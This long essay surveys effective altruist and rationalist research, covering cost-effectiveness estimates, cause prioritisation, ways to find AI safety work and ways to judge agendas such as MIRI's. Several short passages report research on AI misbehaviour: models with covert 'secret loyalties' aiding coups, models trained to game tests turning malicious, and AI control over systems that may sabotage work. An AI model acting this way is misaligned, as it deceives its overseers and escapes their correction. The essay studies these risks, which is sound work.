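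The law's defenders count losses that Matthews's figure may leave out. The shipping industry paid the accounting firm PwC to model a long-term waiver of the law, and PwC estimated that up to $12.2 billion a year in wages would be at risk. Most of the workers would find other jobs, so the actual loss would be smaller. Subtracting the full amount from $17 billion would cut the price of the 1% chance to $480,000. The armed forces also rely on commercial ships and trained sailors in wartime, and neither side has put a convincing value on that.

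Another assumption is that the repeal comes ten years early. If the law would otherwise last 30 more years, a lasting repeal now would be worth three times as much.

Balsa itself calls the economic case "badly under-quantified". In the fundraising letter that Zvi published, it notes that the last official estimate of the law's cost dates from 2002. It paid two academic teams about $60,000 to produce a better estimate but has had no meaningful results so far. Better numbers would be useful because Coefficient has other uses for the money. In *Housing reforms we want to help fund*, Armlovich (2026) calculates that the same bar justifies spending about $470 for each extra home attributable to a grant in six expensive American cities.

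### What the research programmes study

Research on **health and poverty** has the best evidence and is growing quickly. GiveWell's research staff went from 38 to 79 in two years. One of its teams used to assess individual vaccination programmes and now asks what stops children from getting vaccinated. One obstacle is distance, and in 2026 Coefficient paid $6.1 million, on GiveWell's advice, to send vaccinators to remote communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Another $6.3 million paid for giving infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic, after a large randomised trial in which mass treatment cut child deaths by about 14%.

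In **animal welfare**, researchers can't ask animals what they would give up for a better life, so much of the work concerns which animals can suffer, how much, and which reforms would help. Rethink Priorities has shifted towards the animals that get the least attention. Its chief executive, Davis (2025), reports that the organisation helped develop a joint plan to improve the lives of farmed fish in Europe and began similar work on shrimp and insects. Campaigners have had more success with chickens. Coefficient Giving credits groups it funds with winning better conditions for hundreds of millions of them in Europe in 2025.

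Work on **existential risk** now extends well beyond AI systems that escape human control. Forethought studies whether a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI systems might replace both. Forethought's 2025 work led to projects on detecting AI systems with "secret loyalties", which covertly serve one person or faction, and on safeguards that companies could adopt.

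Researchers who study the **long-term future** also ask how good it would be if humanity survived. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be only 10% as good as the best possible one. Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 8% to 10% of the best, while doubling the value of that future would raise it to 16%. Forethought is therefore asking whether liberal democracy would be enough to reach a future close to the best.

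The Center on Long-Term Risk works on futures that contain suffering on a vast scale. In 2025 its researchers helped show that training an AI model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as gaming its tests, can make it malicious in unrelated situations. They also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to produce it when nobody asks. In more theoretical work, the centre's researchers also study how to make conflict between powerful AI systems less destructive. For example, two sides might agree in advance to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

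The newest programme concerns the **possible interests of AI systems**. Nobody knows whether an AI can be conscious, and the main theories of consciousness imply different answers. Rethink Priorities built a model that combines the evidence under many of these theories. In 2025 the organisation also produced what it calls the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. The estimate helps researchers judge how important the problem could become, but it can't show whether any of those minds would feel anything.

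### The complaint of 2020

In 2020 a former organiser of London's effective altruists complained on the EA Forum that almost nobody was doing cause prioritisation research. The organiser used to tell newcomers who asked hard questions that the movement was young and didn't have the answers yet. After several years this excuse was no longer convincing, and malaria nets and AI research were still everyone's top recommendations.

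The organiser blamed incentives more than difficulty. A large funder can act on its own research, and an organisation with a big audience can persuade its readers, but a new research group has neither money nor readers. Groups that start out comparing problems tend to choose one and stay with it, and so do donors. Rethink Priorities had ended up working mainly on animals because it had to follow the funding.

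A researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute agreed with the complaint that there should be more research, but thought it should be of a different kind. Listing every consequence of working on each problem is hopeless, because the consequences interact. Climate economists instead build a simple model of the whole world and look for the policy that gives the best result. The researcher pointed to two recent papers in this style, one on when philanthropists should spend their money and one on how economic growth affects existential risk. Another reader objected that such models' results depend heavily on a few numbers that nobody was measuring. The researcher agreed and didn't expect the institute's new economists to start measuring them soon.

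The institute closed in 2025, a year after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the university has lost both of its best-known centres for this work. There is more activity elsewhere. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invited proposals for new funds, each with one manager responsible for solving one underfunded problem. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea and $10 million to $50 million or more to start work.

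The organiser gave each of five kinds of research a mark out of 10, for a total of 14 out of 50. The table shows those marks and the main changes since.

| Kind of research | Mark in 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Basic studies of many problems, and comparisons between them | 5 | Rethink Priorities has a team for comparisons; Coefficient is looking for new problems to fund |
| Priorities under different moral views | 0 | Rethink Priorities has a "moral parliament" tool, which lets users give several moral views a say in how to divide a budget |
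| What to do with political power or influence instead of money | 2 | Little change among these groups, which mostly advise donors |
| Evidence beyond randomised trials | 1 | GiveWell has a team for new areas such as medical oxygen; Coefficient values housing and shipping reform |
| Practical work on the long-term future | 6 | Forethought has grown; both Oxford institutes have closed |

Research comparing very different problems is still a small field. Davis expected Rethink Priorities to spend about $825,000 of a total $5.75 million in 2025 on the team that does this work, which he calls highly neglected. The movement's biggest funder doesn't fully attempt the comparison, since its single scale covers only benefits to people. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* explains that for farmed animals and the far future, the funder divides its money between several moral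 outlooks. This is a sensible way to handle deep disagreement, but the size of each share is largely a matter of judgement.

### Where rationalists and effective altruists disagree

The two movements share too many members to separate cleanly, but their institutions are easier to tell apart. MIRI, CFAR, Lightcone and the Alignment Research Center have no programmes on global health or farmed animals, while Rethink Priorities expected to spend more on animals in 2025 than on any other research area.

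The disagreement is partly about how far to trust a long argument. MIRI's leaders think the case against superintelligence is strong enough to make halting it the overriding priority. Effective altruist funders are more inclined to spread their money, in case one of their main assumptions is wrong. Rationalists also disagree among themselves, since researchers at Christiano's centre work on a problem that MIRI's leaders have largely given up on.

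They also argue for the same cause in different ways. The LessWrong post *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* recommends repeal for its symbolic and practical effects, and calls the law "the ultimate embodiment of our failures as a nation". Matthews's calculation doesn't count symbolic effects. Mowshowitz, who founded Balsa, says AI has to be his central focus, but he thinks people also need some hope that good things can still happen. An effective altruist could try to put a value on that hope, but would struggle to defend the number.

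Organizations that expect powerful AI soon can still make different choices. MIRI sees this as a reason to put nearly everything into stopping superintelligence. Coefficient is also rapidly expanding its AI work, but it sees this as a reason to spend its global health money sooner too. If the transition goes well, the world may become so much richer that far fewer people need the help later.

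## Finding the work and the surveys of it

The community's research has no central index. Some of it is in academic papers, more is in forum posts, and some exists only on organisations' websites. An outsider who starts with a search engine will mostly find introductions and news coverage. It is quicker to start from a survey and follow its references.

### The order of a search

1. Find the topic in a survey of the field. A good entry names the main people, a few papers and at least one critic. It also supplies the words that researchers use, which are often not the words an outsider would try.
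2. Read the organisation's own agenda and check its date. MIRI's 2014 agenda, for example, describes work that the institute has mostly stopped supporting.
3. Look through forum posts. LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum have topic pages, which collect the posts that users have given the same tag. Users tag unreliably, so search for the main authors' names as well.
4. Search arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. This finds academics who never write on the forums.
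5. Look for critics and for later work that cites the main papers. Google Scholar lists the papers that cite a given paper, and LessWrong lists the posts that link to a given post.

The order matters because each step supplies search terms for the next. Someone who began by searching arXiv for "trigger-action plan" would miss most of the evidence, because psychologists use the term "implementation intentions".

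The search can stop when a whole step turns up nothing that would change the conclusions. Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many works are missing. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant works, another finds 30, and 24 works are in both. The second search found 24 of the first one's 40 works, or 60%. If it found 60% of all relevant works, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 works, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the famous works and miss the obscure ones.

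### The Shallow Review

The best starting point for finding research on AI alignment is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. A typical entry summarizes the agenda, explains how the work is supposed to help, and lists some of the people involved, known critics, funders, the estimated number of full-time workers, and the year's publications. The review's website also groups the agendas by the problem they address. Its *Orthodox Problems* page (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and six for corrigibility.

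The series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which said that most maps of the field were too old to use and that there was no common knowledge of what people had abandoned or renamed. Technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024) spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and the 2025 team spent about two hours on each.

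The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Most of the last increase came from a more thorough search. Arb Research thinks the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become only 360.

*Methodology* describes how the team found work for its review. They collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post about AI. They added four people's link collections, a year of Twitter and several conference pages. Once they had about 300 links, they wrote software to gather more and used a language model to filter the results and tentatively sort them by research agenda. The model systematically missed some relevant work, so the team set it to filter cautiously and then went through the remaining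 links by hand. About a quarter of the 3,300 candidates made it into the review. Ten friends read the 80-page draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

Two hours is still very little. A commenter who had written three critiques of other people's agendas said each took about 100 hours, just to state clearly why they disagreed.

The review had some errors. A reader from AE Studio, whose alignment work has its own entry, pointed out that the three titles listed there didn't exist, although the links led to real work. The reader suspected a language model had made the titles up. The link to a supposed critique was a placeholder that led nowhere. Anyone who uses the review should open each link before citing it.

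The review measures activity, so a long entry isn't evidence of progress. The entry on attacking current AI models to expose their flaws lists 57 publications, and the entry on tiling agents, AI systems that keep their goals while rewriting themselves, lists four. But attacks on existing models are much easier to turn into papers, and Arb Research concedes that the review mostly captures work that people can already write papers about. One reader of the 2024 edition wanted a version that tracked changes over time, but put "progress" in quotation marks because more people working on something doesn't necessarily lead to more useful results.

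### Abandoned and renamed agendas

Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of agendas it knows are inactive. In 2025 the graveyard had only two entries: half of Meta's FAIR laboratory, including a project called JEPA, and an effort to develop a science of AI evaluation. A separate list has three groups, including the company Conjecture, that were still active but had published no technical safety work that Arb knew of.

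The graveyard is far from complete. The 2024 edition had entries for "cyborgism", in which researchers use AI models to extend their own thinking, and for a mathematical scheme called question-answer counterfactual intervals. Neither has an entry in the 2025 edition or its graveyard. The team redrew many of its categories in 2025 and may have merged these two into other agendas, or people may have stopped working on them. To find out, a reader has to compare the editions and then look up the researchers.

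Names change even when the work continues. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope of giving AI something similar. The 2023 edition called this work "social-instinct AGI". The 2024 edition left it out until Byrnes commented, and the 2025 edition calls it "brainlike-AGI safety". Someone who relied on the first version of the 2024 list might have concluded that he had stopped working on it.

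It can also be hard to tell when an agenda has ended. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, broke up in 2024. A reader objected that the 2024 edition presented the team's work as continuing under a new name, and one of the compilers replied that others at OpenAI were continuing something relevant. The 2025 edition says the team has no named successor.

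Arb Research had not published a 2026 edition by 5 December 2026. One may still follow, since the 2024 edition came out on 29 December, but the team has considered replacing the yearly post with a continuously updated list. The latest edition covers work up to 30 November 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more current, having come out in July, but its chapters cover types of research, such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI. It is more useful for learning what its many contributors consider important than for finding out who is working on what.

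### Surveys for donors

Before the Shallow Review, many people relied on Larks, a writer who published a yearly "Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison" from 2016 to 2021. Larks went through the year's papers organisation by organisation, looked at budgets and reserves, and used both to decide where to donate. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* says that, unlike "the late Larks reviews", its main purpose wasn't to direct donations.

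Sorting by organisation makes it easier to see what a group produced with its money. Sorting by agenda brings together people who work on the same problem in different places, including academics with no organisation to donate to. Larks's reviews and *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* are still good introductions to work from before 2022. The latter also estimates how many people worked on each approach and lists several older overviews.

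Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 guide to nonprofits is the closest thing to a successor for donors. It includes groups outside AI and is a good place to find small organisations that haven't published much yet. But Mowshowitz was deciding where money should go rather than indexing research, so the guide may leave out well-funded organisations that do important work.

The editorial for the 2025 Shallow Review grew to about 6,000 words and became a separate post, *AI in 2025* (2025), which gives one author's impressions of the year.

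### What the surveys leave out

The Shallow Review covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects. It leaves out policy, strategy, the misuse of AI and the rights of AI systems, so it misses most of what MIRI now does. It also leaves out research on which problems matter most.

The most surprising omission from all these surveys is research on how to improve human reasoning, since LessWrong describes itself as a community dedicated to improving its members' reasoning and decision-making. The nearest equivalent to a survey of that research is the 2019 discussion of open problems in rationality, which LessWrong's FAQ still links to. A reader who wants something newer has to combine LessWrong's topic pages with CFAR's reports and academic psychology, where useful search terms include "debiasing", "calibration training" and "forecasting tournament".

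The surveys give the impression that the community works almost entirely on AI. This is roughly right for its paid research staff but less accurate for the forums, where much of the unpaid work appears.

### How the forums rank posts

On LessWrong, votes give each post a score called karma, which helps decide how long the post stays near the top of the home page. The site uses the same formula as the technology site Hacker News, which lowers a post's rank as it gets older. The version that people usually quote for Hacker News is:

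rank = (points − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A post with 100 points after 24 hours has a ranking score of 99 / 26^1.8 ≈ 0.28. A post with 20 points after six hours has a score of 19 / 8^1.8 ≈ 0.45, so it ranks higher. The home page is therefore a poor place to look for last month's research, but the archive page lets readers sort by total karma.

LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of, which isn't the same as what they think is true. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, and these votes don't affect karma.

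Established users' votes count for more on both sites. EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the exact weights. A newcomer's ordinary vote is worth 1 point, while someone with 25,000 karma can cast a "strong" vote worth 10. The maximum is 16. The case for weighting is that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new accounts. *Revisiting the karma system* objects that weighting lets a few people decide what everyone sees, which encourages groupthink. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts and already had a strong vote worth 5. Scores also inflate as users accumulate karma, so a post from 2026 with 150 points isn't necessarily more popular than one from 2019 with 100.

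The score also doesn't show disagreement. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 votes for and 30 against gets the same score as one with 20 for and none against.

The size of a post's potential audience matters even more. Staff at the EA Forum found that the ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruist community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. Far more readers can form an opinion about the community than can judge a paper on vaccine trials. *Follow and filter topics (& an update to the “Community” topic)* explains that the forum gives community posts less weight on its front page by default.

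LessWrong has a similar pattern. In the December 2025 ranking from LessWrong (2025), an essay by Yudkowsky on staying sane came first with 491 points, followed by a personal essay about turning 20. Lightcone's fundraising appeal and some advice on running meetups were also in the top five. The only post there about alignment research was Byrnes's essay on why arguments that alignment is hard seem alien to human intuition. A high score is decent evidence that many people found a post worth reading, but a low score is very weak evidence about the quality of a technical post, because few people could have voted on it with confidence.

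Two other filters rely more directly on people's judgement. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to more than 30,000 subscribers. They choose posts they expect to matter for years, so they rarely pick news about an organisation's staff or money.

The Alignment Forum restricts who can publish. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), it had 50 to 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, with a separate karma score, according to its *Welcome and FAQ*. The forum's score separates researchers' votes from the general public's, so it is more useful for technical work, though a small group of colleagues may all overlook the same thing.

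### LessWrong's yearly review

Votes in a post's first week reflect its novelty. Since late 2019, LessWrong has tried to correct for this with a yearly review, in which users reconsider posts that are one to two years old. Users usually spend two weeks nominating posts, four weeks writing reviews and two weeks voting.

Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9, the highest, uses 45. Voters therefore have to prioritize the posts they value most, since 500 points are enough to give a 9 to 11 posts or a 4 to 50 posts.

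*Voting results for the 2024 Review*, published in February 2026, reports that LessWrong chose to display 50 of the 4,826 posts users wrote in 2024, or about 1%. Nominations went to 671 posts, and 196 of those got at least one review and a positive total. Only 363 people voted and 94 wrote reviews. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top 50, so the list favours a few admired writers. On the usual timetable, the results for 2025's posts will come in early 2027.

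The review's organisers argue about whether it is worth the time. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the post that launched the 2024 review, argues that LessWrong needs it because most of the site's questions can't be settled by an easy experiment. A commenter replied that to find out whether the community fools itself, people should look for popular posts that turned out to be false, rather than for the best posts. Another user thought this could easily be done by taking the year's most upvoted posts and removing those that did well in the review. The result is a useful list of possible fads, though a post can also end up on it because nobody reviewed it.

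The rules can also discourage criticism. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one may help a bad post qualify. This is partly offset if the post wins, because LessWrong shows well-received objections beside it. One of the leading posts in the previous review was about AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems that might be trying to sabotage it. Readers who skim the winners see John Wentworth's objection next to that post.

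### A search on the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center's agenda is a good test of the procedure because its name has changed. The 2024 Shallow Review called it "formalizing heuristic arguments", and the 2025 edition called it "heuristic explanations". The centre's researchers now write mostly about "mechanistic" estimates and competing with sampling. A search for only one of these terms would miss part of the work.

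The 2025 entry lists five publications. One is a paper by John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on one of the centre's conjectures, a sign that its ideas have interested established academics. The table shows what each step of the search adds.

| Step | Main finds | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | The "heuristic explanations" entry | The goal, the main names, an estimate of 1 to 10 full-time researchers, and one critic, David Matolcsi |
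| The centre's own writing | *Competing with sampling*; accounts by Mike Winer and Paul Christiano | The current conjecture, its main gaps and Christiano's estimate of the centre's chances |
| Forum posts | Matolcsi's critique | A former researcher's objections to the full plan |
| arXiv | The 2026 paper on wide random networks | The main success so far |
| Critics and later mentions | Christiano's response to Matolcsi; press coverage from November 2026 | Christiano's reasons for continuing, and Winer's more pessimistic estimate |

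A reader who stopped after the survey would have known what the centre was trying to do and who disagreed, but would have missed its best result and Christiano's estimate of its chances, both from 2026. The arXiv step added the most new evidence here, but the paper's title contains neither the centre's name nor "heuristic explanations". A reader would need the phrase "than sampling" or an author's name from an earlier step to find it.

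One more search, using the 2024 name, is worth the few minutes it takes. If it finds only the same people and the same disagreement, the search is finished, and the remaining uncertainty is about whether the approach will work.

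## Judging whether an agenda has made progress

Five kinds of evidence help a reader judge whether an agenda has made progress, though each can mislead. The number of papers is a poor guide, and so is the amount of funding, because funders sometimes pay for work they doubt.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers answered a question they had set themselves | They can do some of what they attempt | The question may have been easy or irrelevant, and finding a better question doesn't count |
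| Other people checked the result | The result is correct | A correct result can be useless, and there may be nobody qualified to check it |
| People outside the community use it | It is good for something | Theory can wait decades for a use, while fashionable or harmful work finds users quickly |
| A forecast came true | The beliefs behind the forecast | Quite different beliefs may lead to the same forecast, and people remember their hits |
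| The researchers gave a frank account of a failure | Their reports of success deserve more trust | Honest people can go on failing, and rivals who hide their failures look better |

MIRI is a good organisation to try these on, because outsiders have reviewed it in unusual detail.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

When Holden Karnofsky assessed the Singularity Institute in 2012, it had published little research that anyone could check, so he judged its arguments and record. He had interviewed its representatives, read most of the Sequences and talked at length with supporters and sceptics. He had three main objections to the plan to build an AI with "Friendly" goals.

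He thought such an AI would be extremely dangerous even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also complained that the institute assumed an AI would be an agent, which acts by itself, when most software is a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route, but the user decides whether to follow it. Finally, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant, because AI would develop in ways nobody had foreseen.

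His complaints about the organisation resembled the tests in the table. Few impressive outsiders had endorsed its views, it published little per person, and it had set no clear goals to be measured against. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to justify this. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, 22% of that year's budget, also bothered him.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, replied that the complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most said nobody there had asked them for advice before. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's candour in the institute's favour, because people who admit a problem are more likely to fix it.

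Yudkowsky replied that a very capable tool would go wrong in much the same way as an agent, because it wouldn't be much easier to design safely. A system administrator in the same discussion made the more practical objection that tools naturally became agents in their work, because they usually gave a program permission to act once it answered questions reliably. AI companies have since done the same with chatbots. Karnofsky's picture of AI fits the chatbots of 2022 better than the agents of 2026. His prediction about Friendliness was half right, because few AI developers use the institute's theory, but many now work on the problem it was meant to solve.

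Karnofsky later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that his views had changed dramatically on subjects including the importance of AI risk and how much weight to give metrics and feedback.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

By 2016 MIRI had mathematics to review, and Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky was helping to run, reviewed it. MIRI submitted five recent results. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what further hires might contribute. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying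 to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

The reviewers mostly found the work respectably difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000.

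Reviewers can rate a paper's technical quality much higher than its importance. One paper reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) was about software that Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built to check proofs about programs that themselves check proofs, to any chosen depth. An outside expert estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb instead of proofs. Another adviser thought it was about as promising as other safety proposals.

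Nate Soares had predicted the reviews in advance, which allows a small test of his judgement. The table shows the chances he gave of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers, which he published afterwards in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | Chance of "good" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Lukewarm |
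| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% | Impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | Little new, and gaps in a proof |

Soares's estimates add up to an expected 0.63 good verdicts, and one paper clearly got one. He was therefore about right on the total but wrong about which paper would do well. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found real errors in "Asymptotic Convergence". A reviewer found several problems in its main proof, and MIRI published clarifications.

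MIRI warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky argued that this was because progress in AI safety is mostly conceptual. For example, people start by joking that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch, then realise that making an AI indifferent to the switch is an unsolved problem. He expected useful solutions to have a core so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but it is hard to tell an idea that only seems obvious afterwards from one that was obvious all along. MIRI could test whether an idea was obvious by giving new researchers the problem before showing them the answer.

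Bayes' theorem shows what the warning implies. Suppose that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress, and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who started at even odds and then read unimpressed reviews should conclude

P(progress | unimpressed) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 47%

so the reviews would hardly matter. But on the same assumptions, an impressed reviewer would raise the probability a good deal:

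P(progress | impressed) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

An organisation that defends itself in this way therefore has a strong reason to look for qualified people who might be impressed.

### One good review and a much larger grant

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) credits a larger grant mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. MIRI got $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, and the review had persuaded it only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years, although it saw the arguments for and against much as it had before.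 The growing grants are therefore poor evidence that experts had come to agree with MIRI.

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's theory of ideal reasoning, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if almost nobody did other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. His main reason for doubt was that he couldn't find a case in which such a complete mathematical description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Still, he wanted some of the work to continue, because few others would pay for it and a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a lot.

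Soares replied with an example from the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of each piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs still have security flaws because of that choice. He thought early mistakes in AI design could be similarly hard to undo. This is a good argument for having some theory before building the system, but it doesn't show that MIRI had the right theory. The dispute was still going five years later, when *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) called the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in the field.

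### The charge of insularity

Open Philanthropy also criticised MIRI for having little contact with universities and almost no practical experience with machine learning. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. One of the outside experts wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted reading the papers quickly. Another complained that "Asymptotic Convergence" reinvented an existing framework and gave unclear definitions.

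Karnofsky made a more serious version of this criticism in 2012. He thought the institute's supporters tended to blame disagreement on other people being less rational, and that the institute was too inclined to hire and listen to people who already shared its assumptions. An organisation with such supporters and staff has trouble discovering its own mistakes.

Soares conceded that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, but pointed out that the standard method one expert had recommended fails on an example in the paper. He said MIRI deliberately looked for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning questions that might not be hard but don't fit any academic department. MIRI's staff later objected that the review had left out the one paper they had written with academics in mind, which Soares had given at least a 40% chance of a good verdict.

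Dewey tried to work out how much of the academics' indifference was due to prejudice. If most of it were, he would have expected careless and dismissive reviews, but the experts described the papers accurately and praised one of them. AI researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had raised. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and researchers at his centre were studying corrigibility. However, few philosophers had noticed MIRI's decision theory, which Dewey believed was a significant step forward for philosophy. He blamed social distance and poor communication. Outsiders' neglect of an agenda is therefore more informative when some of them have read the work.

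### What accurate forecasts show

Forecasts provide a check that depends less on anyone's taste in research. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

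Todd's own forecasts were better than most. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. But his estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued still turned out to be too low.

These results support people who said that powerful AI might come soon, as many rationalists did. They are much weaker evidence that it will kill everyone. Company leaders made the best forecasts in Todd's comparison, and they are still building the technology that MIRI wants to halt. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to end humanity can make the same predictions about next year's test scores. Fast progress supports one part of MIRI's argument, because it leaves less time to study AI systems of roughly human ability before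 stronger ones arrive.

Forecasts of extinction are also very slow to test. Suppose one person puts the risk at 50% over ten years, another puts it at 10%, and both spread it evenly over the decade. The pessimist gives humanity an 81% chance of surviving the first three years (0.5^0.3), and the optimist gives it 97% (0.9^0.3). Someone who trusted them equally at the start should, after three uneventful years, give the pessimist a weight of

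0.81 / (0.81 + 0.97) ≈ 46%

which is hardly a change at all. If the pessimist expects most of the danger to come late in the decade, the quiet years show even less.

A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill fades on other kinds of question, including conditional ones, such as how much more likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins. MIRI's central claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, is a conditional forecast about something that has never happened.

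### How well experts agree

Readers have to rely on expert opinion to judge most safety research. Anthropic distinguishes failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, from problems that people can assess only with their own fallible judgement, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Much of the community's research addresses the second kind.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how reliable that judgement is. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

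At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only scores that researchers had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which one researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and estimated that other experts would agree on 77% of these. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and agreement on a typical pair would be lower.

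The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score about ten points either side of 50%, so this was barely better than guessing. The other models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that directly answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to.

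None of this shows who was right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. The experts also spent an average of only ten minutes on each proposal, with 90 minutes to read and 60 minutes to discuss each batch of 15. A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* thought this was too short to form a considered opinion and noted that the AI had also used little computation. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda and still expected parts of his assessment to be mistaken.

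### Research without an outside check

Some research gives outsiders nothing to judge, and this can be dangerous for the people doing it. The clearest example in or near the community is Leverage Research, a Bay Area institute with its own theory of psychology. According to Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, its researchers drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. They also used "belief reporting", in which people firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed.

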